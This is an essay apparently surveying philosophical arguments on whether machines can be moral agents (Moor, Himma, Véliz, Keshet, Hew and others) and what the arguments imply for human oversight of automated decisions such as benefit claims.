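# Limits on Building Artificial Moral Agents and What They Mean for Human Oversight of Automated Decisions

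## What an artificial moral agent is and what would count as a limit

An artificial moral agent is a machine that makes moral decisions and acts on them. A moral agent is a being that can act on moral considerations and that, on the usual understanding, other people can fairly praise or blame for what it does. A healthy adult is a moral agent, but a newborn baby is not, and neither is a thunderstorm, even if it causes damage. Philosophers and computer scientists study whether a machine could be a moral agent, and how to build one, in a field called machine ethics. Some of this work is practical. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 48 machines with an explicit ethical component that researchers had built or had described in enough detail to build.

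Interest in whether machines can be moral agents has grown because machines have taken over parts of jobs in which people used to make the moral choices. Tolmeijer and colleagues mention drivers, credit assessors, doctors and soldiers. If no machine can be a moral agent, perhaps a person should stay in charge of such work. Judging that requires knowing what would make a machine a moral agent and how strictly the arguments rule one out.

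### Four grades of ethical machine

The philosopher James Moor set out the best-known classification, which has four grades of ethical agent, in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006) and went through it again in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007).

An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone meant them to. Moor's example is a computerised watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine, for example, is built to pay out the right sum but has no concept of honesty. An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethically relevant information in many kinds of situation, work out what to do, and resolve conflicts between principles. Moor had to take his example from fiction, Isaac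 Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, does all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something).

Moor allowed that one machine can belong to several grades and that the line between implicit and explicit agents may be a matter of degree. He advised researchers to aim for explicit agents rather than full ones, since he thought robots were unlikely to become full agents in the foreseeable future, if ever. But he described explicit agents as acting *from* ethics, not merely in line with it, and many philosophers would say that only a full agent can do that. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent, and I think most readers would find the objection fair. They point out that one can doubt whether an aircraft's autopilot, their own example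 of an implicit ethical agent, is an agent at all.

### Two definitions of moral agency

On the standard view in philosophy, a moral agent needs mental states such as intentions, and usually consciousness. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma starts from the idea that having moral duties means being accountable for keeping them. He thinks this requires being able to choose one's acts freely and knowing right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles such as the one against deliberately harming people, recognizing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in plain cases. Himma adds that both capacities seem to require consciousness, because praise and punishment make sense only for a being that can feel something like pride or shame.

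The functional view does not require a moral agent to have an inner life. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, look for three features instead. Interactivity means that a system changes its state in response to a stimulus. Autonomy means that it can also change state without a stimulus, and adaptability means that it can change the rules by which its state changes. A system has these features only relative to a "level of abstraction", the set of observable features chosen to describe it. Floridi and Sanders define morality as a threshold on those observables, so that an agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if some action violates it. They admit that their approach greatly enlarges the class of moral agents. Their word "autonomy" can also mislead, since it has little to do with the self-government that philosophers usually mean by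 it. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, replace it with "independence".

Consider a program that decides claims for a disability benefit. It is interactive because it receives applications and grants or refuses them. It is autonomous in the functional sense because it periodically reviews open cases without being prompted and stops payments where the records no longer match. It is adaptable because it changes the weight it gives to medical evidence when tribunals overturn its refusals. Suppose the threshold is that no eligible claimant goes unpaid for more than a month. On the functional definition, the program is a moral agent, and it becomes an evil one the first time an eligible claimant waits longer. On Himma's definition, it is not a moral agent because, as far as anyone can tell, nothing in it understands what losing the money means to the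 claimant, and blaming it would be pointless.

The program is the same under both verdicts. Even the functional verdict can change with the level of abstraction. A programmer who describes the software by its source code may find one fixed procedure for adjusting the weights, and at that level the program does not count as adaptable. Moor's grades offer another classification, under which the program has an ethical impact whatever its design. It is an implicit ethical agent if its builders made it unable to stop a payment without warning, and an explicit one only if it can weigh considerations such as hardship against fairness to other claimants.

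Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Himma uses "accountable" to mean morally responsible. Floridi and Sanders, in a passage that Tolmeijer and colleagues quote, call an agent accountable when it is the source of a morally significant effect, and responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. The benefits program could then be accountable in their sense while both sides agree that nobody should blame it. Behdadi and Munthe conclude that it is often unclear whether the opponents are answering the same question. The philosopher Jen Semler takes a position between the two sides. She still requires criteria such as moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons, but argues that a being could meet them without consciousness. MINT Lab's *Moral Agency Without Consciousness* summarises her argument.

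### Written rules and learned behaviour

Designers have two basic ways of getting moral behaviour into a machine, which Allen and colleagues (2005) called top-down and bottom-up in *Artificial morality*. In top-down construction, the designer writes a moral theory or a list of duties into the software as rules, and the program applies them to the facts to decide what to do. A top-down benefits program would contain the conditions in the statute, such as an income below a set figure or a certificate from a doctor. In bottom-up construction, the program learns a pattern from trial and error or from examples, perhaps a hundred thousand past decisions by caseworkers, without anyone writing the moral rules.

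Hybrids combine the two. *Perspectives about artificial moral agents* (Martinho, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021) cites GenEth, a program for analysing ethical dilemmas, as an existing artificial moral agent. GenEth learns from cases by searching for general logical rules that fit them, so a person can read the principle it learns.

Rules are easy to inspect but tend to go wrong in cases nobody foresaw. Moor observes that Asimov's first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, so a robot that took this literally might have to leave its owner and travel the world preventing harm. A program that learns from caseworkers avoids that problem but may also learn their prejudices, and there may be no line of code that explains why it rejected a claim. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, get most of their behaviour bottom-up. An argument that nobody can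 write morality down as rules therefore counts directly against top-down machines, but needs a further step to apply to machines that learned from examples.

### What a claim of impossibility has to contain

To show that machines cannot be moral agents, one must identify a property that moral agency requires and explain why no machine can have it. Many arguments include only one of these steps. Himma argues that moral agency requires consciousness, but Behdadi and Munthe report that he also thinks a machine could be conscious if it were sophisticated enough and sufficiently like a human being. A proof that no program can solve a certain problem establishes a limit on machines, but it has no bearing on moral agency until someone shows that a moral agent must be able to solve that problem.

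A proposed limit on artificial moral agents can be checked against human beings. If people also lack the property that machines are said to lack, then either moral agency does not require it or there are no moral agents. One scholar in the survey by Martinho and colleagues used this argument against requiring free will, saying that humans probably lack the radical kind too. Moor argued similarly about algorithms. Even if no algorithm settles every ethical question, people still reach decent decisions by some procedure, and he asked why a robot could not have a similar one.

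One shortcut is to count only full ethical agents as agents, a view that *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* (Wandmacher, 2016) defends against Moor. If this view is right, watches and cash machines were never agents, but it remains open whether a future machine could be a full ethical agent.

"Cannot" can express claims of four different strengths, and using evidence for one to support another causes much confusion.

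The strongest claim is that no machine can be a moral agent. Tests cannot establish this, because each test examines only a particular system. Establishing it would require an argument from the concept of moral agency or a mathematical proof that covers every possible program, though such a proof would not apply to a machine whose workings no program can capture. A single machine that was clearly a moral agent would refute the claim.

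A more modest claim is that moral agency is out of reach for foreseeable technology. Test results and engineering experience do bear on this claim, as do reasons to think that the failures will persist. Such claims can become outdated. In 2007, Moor thought the most serious objection to robot ethics was probably that computers lacked common-sense knowledge. Nothing in the concept of a computer implies that they must lack it, so whether they still do should be checked against current systems.

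Other arguments show, at most, that no machine could be a perfect moral judge. A proof that every procedure must fail on some cases would support this, as would a proof that two reasonable demands on a decision cannot both be met. But caseworkers and judges are not perfect either, and Moor said that robots, like people, need not be perfect to be competent. For the benefits program, the practical question would be how often and how badly it goes wrong compared with the people who would otherwise do the work.

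The remaining claim is that nobody could verify that a machine is a moral agent. It depends on the difference between moral performance, which is producing morally acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. The benefits program might decide a thousand claims well by relying on some accidental feature of how the forms are filled in. Experiments in which a system passes a moral test for the wrong reasons would support this claim, as would a proof that no general checking procedure exists. Such evidence would show only that outsiders cannot tell whether the machine is a moral agent.

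The same problem arises with people, since no one has direct access to another person's mind. Floridi and Sanders take that as a reason to drop mental states from the definition. Behdadi and Munthe compare this with a proposal by the philosopher Johansson, who keeps mental states in the definition but would treat any machine that shows the usual outward signs of them as if it had them. Moor preferred to examine a robot's justifications and gather evidence of its competence one area at a time. This is sensible, but a machine might give a persuasive justification that had no part in producing its decision.

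Scholars in the field are a long way from agreement on any of this. Martinho and colleagues drew 203 statements about artificial moral agents from scholarly and popular writing, cut them down to 45, and invited 277 scholars who had published on AI ethics to sort them on a grid from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement. Fifty finished, in the second half of 2020. The method, Q-methodology, groups people who sort the statements alike, and it produced five outlooks:

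- building moral machines is the way forward;
- verification and governance make machines safe enough without any artificial morality;
- machines must stay uncertain about morality and hold human values, or they may threaten human survival;
- machines cannot moralise, because they lack free will and understanding;
- machines will be better moral agents than humans.

The method does not show how common each outlook is, and the answers predate ChatGPT. The comments may be more revealing than the groups, because scholars who sorted the statements in much the same way made claims of quite different strength. Among those who held that machines cannot moralise, one called computers "ultimately and intrinsically incapable of understanding in human terms", while another saw no reason to think a machine moral agent impossible in principle.

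### Forms of human oversight

Even the strongest claim that artificial moral agents are impossible does not by itself show that a person must decide anything. That conclusion also requires the premise that only a moral agent may make certain decisions. And "a person decides" can describe very different arrangements. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator in monitoring, a definition that many arrangements could meet.

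With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. If a benefits program recommends refusing a claim, a caseworker has to sign the refusal before the claimant hears anything. With a human on the loop, the program grants and refuses claims by itself while an official watches and can step in, for instance to halt a run of refusals that looks wrong. That only helps if the official notices in time. With review after the fact, a person looks at a decision only after it has taken effect, when the claimant appeals or an auditor samples the case. A claimant who was wrongly refused may by then have gone months without money. Approval in advance, however, slows down every claim, including the great majority that nobody would dispute. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight of processing that is likely to put people's rights at high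 risk, and says lighter arrangements may be enough for the rest.

Some reasons to want a person in charge have nothing to do with the limits of machines. Moor imagines a robot that is perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal, and says she would probably still want to choose it herself, with good reason. But he also thought a robot might have distributed aid in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina more fairly than the incompetent human relief effort did.

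## Arguments that moral agency needs consciousness, reasons or self-made rules

A robot that shared out aid fairly after a hurricane would do good whether or not it was a moral agent. Philosophers who deny that it could be one mostly argue that it lacks conscious feeling, cannot act for reasons, or follows rules it did not make.

### Consciousness and feeling

Himma's argument starts from accountability:

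1. A moral agent is accountable for what it does.
2. Holding something accountable makes sense only if it can have conscious experiences such as pride and shame.
3. Machines have no conscious experiences.
4. So machines are not moral agents.

Semler objects to the second premise by distinguishing deserving praise from enjoying it. If people praise someone partly to make them happy, that purpose does not apply to a machine that feels nothing. But the machine might still have done the right thing for the right reason, which she thinks is enough to make it praiseworthy. The third premise is no more secure, because Himma accepts that a sufficiently humanlike machine could be conscious. The argument therefore excludes only machines that are not conscious.

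Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, gives a fuller account of what feeling contributes. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity or betray a friend just as people do, without ever feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks that algorithms are already something like this, since they duplicate some of the things people do. Her argument runs:

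1. To act for a moral reason, a being must value something, so that the reason matters to it.
2. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
3. Algorithms cannot feel.
4. So algorithms cannot act for moral reasons and are not moral agents.

If someone is struggling with heavy shopping, their aching arms give a person a reason to help. Véliz argues that they would only trigger an instruction in a robot that offered the same help, because the robot has no desires and no idea how aching arms feel. She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. She does not require much experience. For example, someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what pain is like. Her view also merges two of Moor's grades, since nothing could be an explicit ethical agent without being a full one.

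Semler's main reply is that a being could learn what matters morally about pain without feeling it. It could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. People already rely on such knowledge when they judge that hurting an octopus is wrong, since nobody can imagine what an octopus's suffering is like. Semler also argues that desire is no special obstacle, because the most popular philosophical account defines a desire by how it combines with beliefs to produce action. Wanting a marker pen to write on a whiteboard need not involve any feeling. In the same sense, a machine might want others to be well off.

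The octopus example is weaker than it looks, because the people who worry about octopuses all know what pain is like, and Véliz requires only that. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness, so her claim that such a being is possible is partly speculative. Still, her reply makes the disagreement more precise. A defender of Véliz has to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why having once burnt a finger would supply what is missing, even for wrongs that have little to do with physical pain, such as fraud or disloyalty.

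Véliz uses psychopaths as evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral agency. They can be highly intelligent and can discuss moral arguments, but they feel no remorse or sympathy, and she concludes that they cannot appreciate morality. Semler suggests two other explanations, that psychopaths may understand morality but be bad moral agents, or that they may fail because they are poor at governing themselves rationally. As long as all three explanations fit, the example does little to show whether moral agency requires more than intelligence.

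Some of Véliz's examples are also out of date. She wrote that people can reprogram an algorithm but can't persuade it with good reasons, and that no algorithm can assess the purpose it was built for. Today's chatbots often change an answer when a user makes a good case, and they give moral explanations for refusing some tasks. Her second premise still holds, because a zombie would do the same. But an observer can no longer tell a zombie from a conscious being by trying to reason with it.

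Behdadi and Munthe would rather make less depend on consciousness. They think that most of what people expect of a moral agent, such as rational choice and moral competence, consists of dispositions to respond in certain ways to certain situations. A machine could have those whether or not it felt anything. They add the precautionary argument that, in cases of doubt, wrongly treating something as a moral agent is better than wrongly excluding one. Véliz sees the greater danger in wrongly including machines, because if people start blaming algorithms, those who designed, commissioned and audited them may escape blame.

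Both of these are reasons to treat machines in a certain way, not evidence about whether machines are moral agents. Even if a ministry's benefits software were a moral agent, a government could refuse to let the ministry blame it, much as an employer can be liable for what an employee does.

### Companies as agents without feelings

Companies may be a real case of moral agency without feeling. List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that organisations such as companies, courts and states are agents in their own right, because social scientists cannot explain what they do without attributing beliefs and goals to them. To be responsible as well, an agent must be able to judge whether its options are right or wrong and act on that judgement, and it must have the necessary information and control over its choice. A well-organised company can meet these conditions through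 its procedures, for instance by giving an ethics committee the power to stop a project. Yet few people think that the company itself, as distinct from its staff, has feelings such as shame.

One of List's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List suggests that holding the company itself responsible might have put this right. He adds that a company is not responsible just because it would be convenient to have someone to blame, any more than a hurricane is responsible for the damage it does when no person is. The company has to meet the conditions for responsibility, and so would a machine. List sees no reason in principle why having electronic parts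 should prevent a machine from meeting them, though he did not think the systems of 2021 came close.

Unlike a machine, a company consists of conscious people. List considers the objection that a company responds to moral reasons only because some of its members do. He replies that the organisation's response is what counts, however it comes about, and that a machine would just need a different mechanism. But Véliz would deny that any mechanism without feeling could make a machine respond to moral reasons, so List's reply assumes part of what is in dispute. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject the comparison altogether, arguing that companies and AI agents differ in ways that make one a poor model for the other.

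If companies are moral agents, then not every moral agent has feelings of its own. Moral agency might still require feeling somewhere within the agent, such as in the people who make up a company.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser made a related objection to autonomous weapons in 2015. Besides arguing that nobody can put moral judgement into rules, they held that a machine could not act for the right reasons even if it always did the right thing. Applied to moral agency in general, the argument is:

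1. A moral agent must be able to do what is right for the reasons that make it right.
2. This takes consciousness, practical wisdom and moral intuition.
3. No machine could have these.
4. So no machine could be a moral agent, even if its decisions matched or beat those of a good person.

Many people would think it wrong to send a soldier to war who kills out of racial hatred, even if he kills only legitimate targets and never breaks the laws of war. Purves and colleagues compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier, who is unmoved by moral reasons. They consider this a strong but not absolute objection to such weapons, since weapons that made far fewer mistakes than soldiers might still be the better choice. Their argument is that a machine would lack moral competence even if its moral decisions were flawless, so no score on a test of those decisions could refute it.

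Behdadi and Munthe object that the third premise begs the question unless something else supports it. If beliefs, desires and reasoning are dispositions, a machine could have them and might develop practical wisdom from them, as people do. Semler gives the example of a being that believes helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and helps because of that belief and desire. The being seems to have acted for a moral reason, and she finds no explanation in Purves and colleagues of why a lack of consciousness would prevent this.

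The criticism is fair. People acquire practical wisdom and good intuitions through experience, and a machine might be able to do so too. That leaves consciousness as the only one of the three things in the second premise that a machine could not simply learn. The argument then depends on something like Véliz's claim that only a feeling being can value anything.

### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, directs the demand for reasons at large language models in particular. The argument depends on a distinction between two ways of being about something. When a person sees a dog and thinks "there is a dog in the yard", the thought means something to the person who has it. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. If there is no dog,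 the person is mistaken, whereas a thermometer with a wrong reading is merely faulty. Slightly condensed, the argument is:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to its actions and answer for them can be morally responsible.
2. Such commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard actions as one's own.
3. Language models have neither.
4. So language models are not morally responsible for what they produce.

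Keshet identifies this kind of agency with the free will that responsibility requires, and the paper's title refers to the tempting mistake of seeing such freedom in a language model's random sampling. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling procedure then draws one at random. If a model that decides benefit claims gives "grant" a probability of 60 per cent and "refuse" 40 per cent, it may grant a claim on one run and refuse the same claim on the next. Keshet is surely right that this is not choice, because a random draw, like a coin toss, does not express a commitment.

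But someone who thinks that models might make choices can locate the choice in the computation that produced the 60 and 40 percent probabilities, rather than in the draw. An operator can switch the draw off and always take the most probable token, a method that Keshet also describes. The model would then grant the claim every time, but it would be just as unclear whether it had weighed anything, because that depends on the computation.

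Keshet argues that this computation involves no grasp of reasons, partly because of how models are trained. On this account, models learn to predict the next token in human text from the real preceding words, not from their own output, and sampling happens only after training. The training objective reflects how people use words, not whether what they write is true.

That describes the first stage of training well, but not reinforcement learning, which developers now routinely add afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the model samples whole answers, a scorer grades them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The scorer may be a person, another model, or an automatic check of whether a program runs or a sum is correct. So sampling is part of training, and the model learns from its own attempts. When the scorer checks for correctness, what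 the model learns depends on more than which words usually follow which. Keshet discusses reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, but treats them as ways of prompting a next-token predictor and searching through its outputs.

Correcting the account of training does not refute the conclusion. A defender of Keshet could say that reward only calibrates the model, and that a calibrated thermometer is still a thermometer. Keshet's argument also draws on two older ones. John Searle argued in 1980 that handling symbols according to rules is not enough for understanding them, which philosophers have disputed ever since. Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that symbols must be connected to something other than more symbols before they can mean anything to the system that uses them. Keshet extends Harnad's argument to models that also take in images and sound, citing evidence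 that they rely too heavily on text. But this evidence concerns particular models, and later ones may not have the same fault.

Compatibilists, who hold that free will can exist even if every action has prior causes, offer a different answer. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed one of the best-known versions in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They argue that an agent has the control needed for responsibility if the process that leads to its action is the agent's own and responds to reasons, so that it could have led to a different action if there had been good reason for one.

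Keshet replies that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern a model's behaviour, but this is a false contrast. Electrical and chemical events govern what a brain does, and compatibilists do not conclude that people never respond to reasons. One can test whether a process responds to reasons by changing them. Suppose a model recommends refusing a benefit because a medical certificate arrived late. An examiner could add that the claimant was in hospital when the certificate was due and see whether the recommendation changes. If the examiner then changes only the claimant's name or the layout of the form, the recommendation should stay the same. Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into noticing the relevant facts, counting them for or against an action, and adjusting the decision when they change. Examiners can test for all three, at least in behaviour.

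Fischer and Ravizza also require ownership, which is harder to test than responsiveness to reasons. On their account, people make the process their own by coming to see themselves as the source of what they do and as fair targets of praise and blame. A chatbot can easily produce sentences saying that it sees itself this way, but it is unclear what would show that it does. Keshet points out that a model may produce a claim that people ought to keep promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without treating either as binding. People are inconsistent too, but others can remind them of what they said and expect them to account for it.

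### Tracing where a machine's rules came from

Hew (2014), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, bases the argument on where a machine's rules came from, rather than on consciousness or reasons. Hew starts with a mousetrap, which follows a simple rule that it closes if the pressure on the trigger exceeds a threshold. People supplied that rule when they designed, built and set the trap, so they hold all the responsibility for what it does.

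To generalise, Hew traces the rules of any system to whatever supplied them, then traces the rules of that supplier, and so on. Write S₀ for the system, S₁ for something that supplied its rules, and S₂ for something that supplied the rules of S₁. Because a system can have several suppliers, several chains may lead back from it. The argument is then:

1. S₀ is not a moral agent if every chain S₀, S₁, S₂, … reaches, after a finite number of steps, a human who is external to all the systems before that point.
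2. For every machine that people could build with foreseeable technology, every chain does reach such a human.
3. So no such machine is a moral agent, and the humans at the ends of the chains are responsible for what it does.

The word "external" keeps Hew's first premise from excluding people. Someone who decides to lie in wait for the mouse may deserve praise or blame for it, even though that system includes a human being. The premise gives only a necessary condition for moral agency, so a system can meet it without being a moral agent.

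Hew examines seven technologies that might seem to make their own rules. A self-replicating program copies itself, but a programmer wrote it. Self-modifying code changes as it runs, except for the part that makes the changes. A machine-learning system alters how it turns inputs into outputs, while the program that does the learning stays fixed. Some adaptive systems can also adjust how they adapt, but only by a fixed procedure. Self-organising systems, such as a computer that configures a newly attached device by itself, follow an algorithm that somebody supplied. In evolutionary computing, a population of candidate solutions grows and shrinks over many rounds, but a programmer specifies how new candidates arise and which survive. Even hypercomputation, a theoretical kind of computing that could do what no ordinary computer can, would run on rules from a programmer.

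A machine's rules might not trace back to a person if machines rewrote each other in a loop. Suppose machine A builds machine B, and B then rewrites A until its rules bear no resemblance to the original ones. Tracing A's rules would lead to B, then back to A, and never to a person. Hew does not call this impossible, only out of reach of foreseeable technology. Neural networks looked like a possible route to it, but not if people determined the network's settings by training it.

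### A model that learned from another model

Developers now train models partly on feedback from earlier models. Suppose a ministry uses a language model, B, to decide benefit claims. The developer first trained B on human writing. B then drafted pairs of answers to sample claims, and an older model, A, marked the better answer in each pair, following principles that the developer's staff had written. Further training adjusted B towards the answers that A had marked.

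One chain from B leads to the training program and the engineers who wrote it, and another leads to the texts and the people who wrote them. A third, longer chain leads through the feedback to A, and from there to the people who wrote A's training program and texts. All three chains end with people, so on this account B is not a moral agent, and more generations of models would only add more steps. The result for responsibility is odder, because these people include everyone whose writing went into the training. Hew leaves open how to divide responsibility among them.

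B learned partly from its own drafts, so it helped to supply its own rules, and the chain B, B, B, … never reaches a person. Hew would probably reply that B consists of a part that training changes and a fixed program that makes the changes, and that B's rules come from that program alone. Whether this is justified depends on what counts as supplying a rule. Under the formal criterion, a system escapes if even one chain never ends, so B already escapes if contributing to the result is enough. But Hew also advises ethicists to look out for machines whose changes erase everything that people originally supplied, and B is far from meeting that stricter standard.

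In 2026 AI systems are also doing a growing share of the research that produces their successors. This weakens a step in Hew's argument. For most of the seven technologies, Hew relied on the claim that the part making the changes keeps the form a human programmer gave it. If a model wrote its successor's training program, no human programmer gave that program its form. But a model can supply rules only to later models, and people built the earliest ones. So even if AI did all the research, the chain of makers would be longer but would still lead back to people.

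That assumes each model is a separate system. Hew gives no rule for deciding when two versions are the same system, so someone could also describe a company's successive models as one system that keeps rewriting itself, including its methods of learning. On that description, AI research already has part of the loop's structure, and it would have the whole structure once nothing supplied by people was left. People still decide what most of this research is for, so the loop has not closed. But the 2014 forecast that it lies beyond foreseeable technology is much less reliable now.

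Hew also rejects the idea that responsibility might dwindle along a very long chain. If machines build machines for very many generations and the last one makes an ordinary mousetrap, the people who began the process are still responsible for it, because the intervening machines do not change what a mousetrap is. This is a good reply, but it raises a problem for the criterion. The reply depends on what the mousetrap is, not how it came about, whereas the criterion considers only how a thing came about. Like the mousetrap, a branch that happened to fall on a mouse would deserve no praise, although nobody supplied it with rules. The likely explanation is that neither object can understand or respond to anything, and this explanation again relies on consciousness and reasons.

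### Whether people supply their own rules

To avoid excluding ordinary adults from the criterion, Hew stipulates that an adult "in her right mind" is one of the suppliers of her own rules. One of the chains traced back from her therefore keeps returning to her without end. The only support for this stipulation is that it gives the right result, since people generally regard such an adult as a moral agent.

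Her upbringing makes that hard to accept without more argument. Parents and teachers gave her most of her early moral rules, and she inherited the brain with which she later revised them. Behdadi and Munthe raise this objection to every argument that machines cannot be moral agents because someone designed them, since genes and childhood lessons are also a kind of programming from outside. A condition strict enough to exclude all designed machines therefore seems to exclude people too. Hew also divides a learning machine into a part that changes and a fixed part that changes it, but treats an adult as one thing. If Hew divided her the same way, her chains would lead back to her parents.

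Hew could justify exempting adults instead of stipulating it. The mousetrap, as originally described, acts entirely at the volition of the people who made and set it. Parents choose some of what they teach, but they do not choose how a child's brain learns. If a chain counted against moral agency only when it ended with someone who had decided what the rules should be, adults would not need a special exemption. But moral agency would then depend on whether someone had designed the agent. Suppose two women have the same character and abilities, and have thought equally hard about how to live. One had an ordinary conception and childhood, while scientists wrote the other's genome and brought her up according to a detailed plan. The amended criterion would deny moral agency only to the second woman, and few people would accept that.

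Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, gives a reason why design might still matter. People do not normally hold someone responsible for a choice that others covertly manipulated them into making. Courtenage argues that a machine is in a similar position because its designers determined the beliefs and desires on which it bases its choices. Himma gives a comparable example of a person injected by someone else with a drug that causes uncontrollable rage. Companies differ, according to Courtenage, because they choose through human members who have free will. This would explain why companies can be responsible and machines cannot, without appealing to feeling.

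The comparison with manipulation is imperfect because a manipulator or a drug interferes with a character the victim already has, whereas a machine has no character before its designers give it one. Design is more like genes and early childhood in this way. List argues that machines could be responsible by comparing designers to parents, who do a great deal to make people who they are but whom nobody normally holds responsible for what their adult children do. Courtenage concedes that a machine with a sufficiently abstract, high-level design might be free enough to be responsible.

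That makes it a question of how much control the designer has. Developers choose the character they want a language model to have, train it towards that character and test the result. Few parents have that much control over a child, though the developers' control might seem weaker because nobody writes the model's answers line by line.

### What each argument would establish

Even if they were sound, the arguments would support conclusions of different strength.

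| Argument | What it would establish | Does it depend on an unsettled question about consciousness? |
|---|---|---|
| Himma | Machines without consciousness are not moral agents, though a conscious machine might be | Yes: whether machines are or could be conscious |
| Véliz | Machines without feeling cannot act for moral reasons | Yes: whether machines can feel, and whether valuing requires feeling |
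| Purves and colleagues | No machine could have moral competence, however good its performance | Yes, unless practical wisdom or intuition is out of reach for some other reason |
| Keshet | Language models of the present type are not morally responsible | Partly: it is unclear whether anything can have meaning for a system that has no experience |
| Hew | Machines built with the technology foreseeable in 2014 are not moral agents | No, but it depends on what counts as supplying a rule |

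Only Purves and colleagues reach the strongest kind of conclusion, that no machine could ever be a moral agent, and they assume that no machine could be conscious. There is no agreed test for machine consciousness. Rejecting all five arguments would not show that any present machine is a moral agent. Semler thinks that consciousness is unnecessary for moral agency, but still excludes simple chatbots and expects the other required abilities to be difficult to build.

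## The argument that moral judgement cannot be put into rules

Some philosophers argue that judging well takes more than applying rules, that computers can only apply rules, and that machines therefore cannot make moral judgements. This argument need not involve consciousness. Its first premise rests on uncodifiability, the claim that no finite set of rules captures what a good moral judge would decide in every case.

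### Why rules might run out

Aristotle warned readers of the *Nicomachean Ethics* not to expect more exactness than a subject allows. Courage usually does people good, but some have died of it, so general statements in ethics are only usually true. He thought the same about law. Legislators have to write in general terms, and sooner or later applying a statute to a case they did not foresee would be unjust. A good judge then decides as the legislators would have if they had known about the case.

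McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, developed this idea by asking what a kind person knows. Suppose a plan will upset one person, but another has a right to see it carried out. Someone who always spared people's feelings would do the wrong thing. A truly kind person must notice that the right matters more than the upset, and a fair person notices the same thing. McDowell concluded that the virtues are a single sensitivity to what situations require, rather than separate skills.

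McDowell opposes the view that moral reasoning is deduction. On that view, we reach a verdict by applying a general rule, such as "claimants who apply late without a good excuse lose a month's payment", to the facts of a case. This works only if someone can write the rule down. He thinks that, however subtle the rules, there would always be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong".

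This is an appeal to experience, not a proof, and McDowell spends more effort explaining why people resist it. As Ball, Helliwell and Rossi (2025) describe the difficulty in *Can Machines Act Ethically?*, acting rationally requires acting consistently, and it is hard to see how anyone could be consistent without following a rule. McDowell answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil told to keep adding 2 does so correctly up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008, and sees no mistake. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fitted the intended rule, but also a different one. If stating a rule does not guarantee consistency even in arithmetic, the lack of a complete rulebook does not make moral judgement irrational.

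McDowell's argument is easier to resist if a virtue need not always lead to the right act. The rule that sparing someone's feelings counts in favour of an act might have no exceptions, even though other considerations can outweigh it. But people would still have to decide how much weight to give to feelings, and W. D. Ross, who drew up a list of duties of this kind, thought they could only study each situation and form a considered opinion.

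Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, goes further than McDowell and holds that moral reasoning does not need principles at all, because a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another. An example from *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (Graff, 2024) can illustrate this. A care robot reminds an elderly man to take his medicine, he refuses, and the robot has to decide whether to tell his family. If told, they would involve themselves in his treatment, which is normally a reason to tell them. But if they are overbearing and he is struggling to keep some say over his own life, it is a reason not to.

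Someone who believes in moral principles can reply that the man's health and independence count the same way in both cases, and that only the effect of the family's involvement differs. Even if such principles are true, it may be impossible to put moral judgement into rules, because knowing when and how to apply the principles may itself take judgement.

### Two meanings of following a code

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, used uncodifiability against autonomous weapons, alongside their argument about right reasons:

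1. Moral judgement cannot be codified.
2. Machines can only follow codes.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

They intend the conclusion to cover every future machine. They cite McDowell and Dancy for the first premise, but also philosophers who do believe in general principles, such as John Stuart Mill, who accepted that rules of conduct always need exceptions. They rely on Hubert Dreyfus for the second premise. He argued that a computer works from a list of separate instructions, and that no such list could reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions.

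The second premise gets much less defence than the first. A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), points out two ways around it. A program could learn from sample cases, or engineers could emulate a human brain on a computer.

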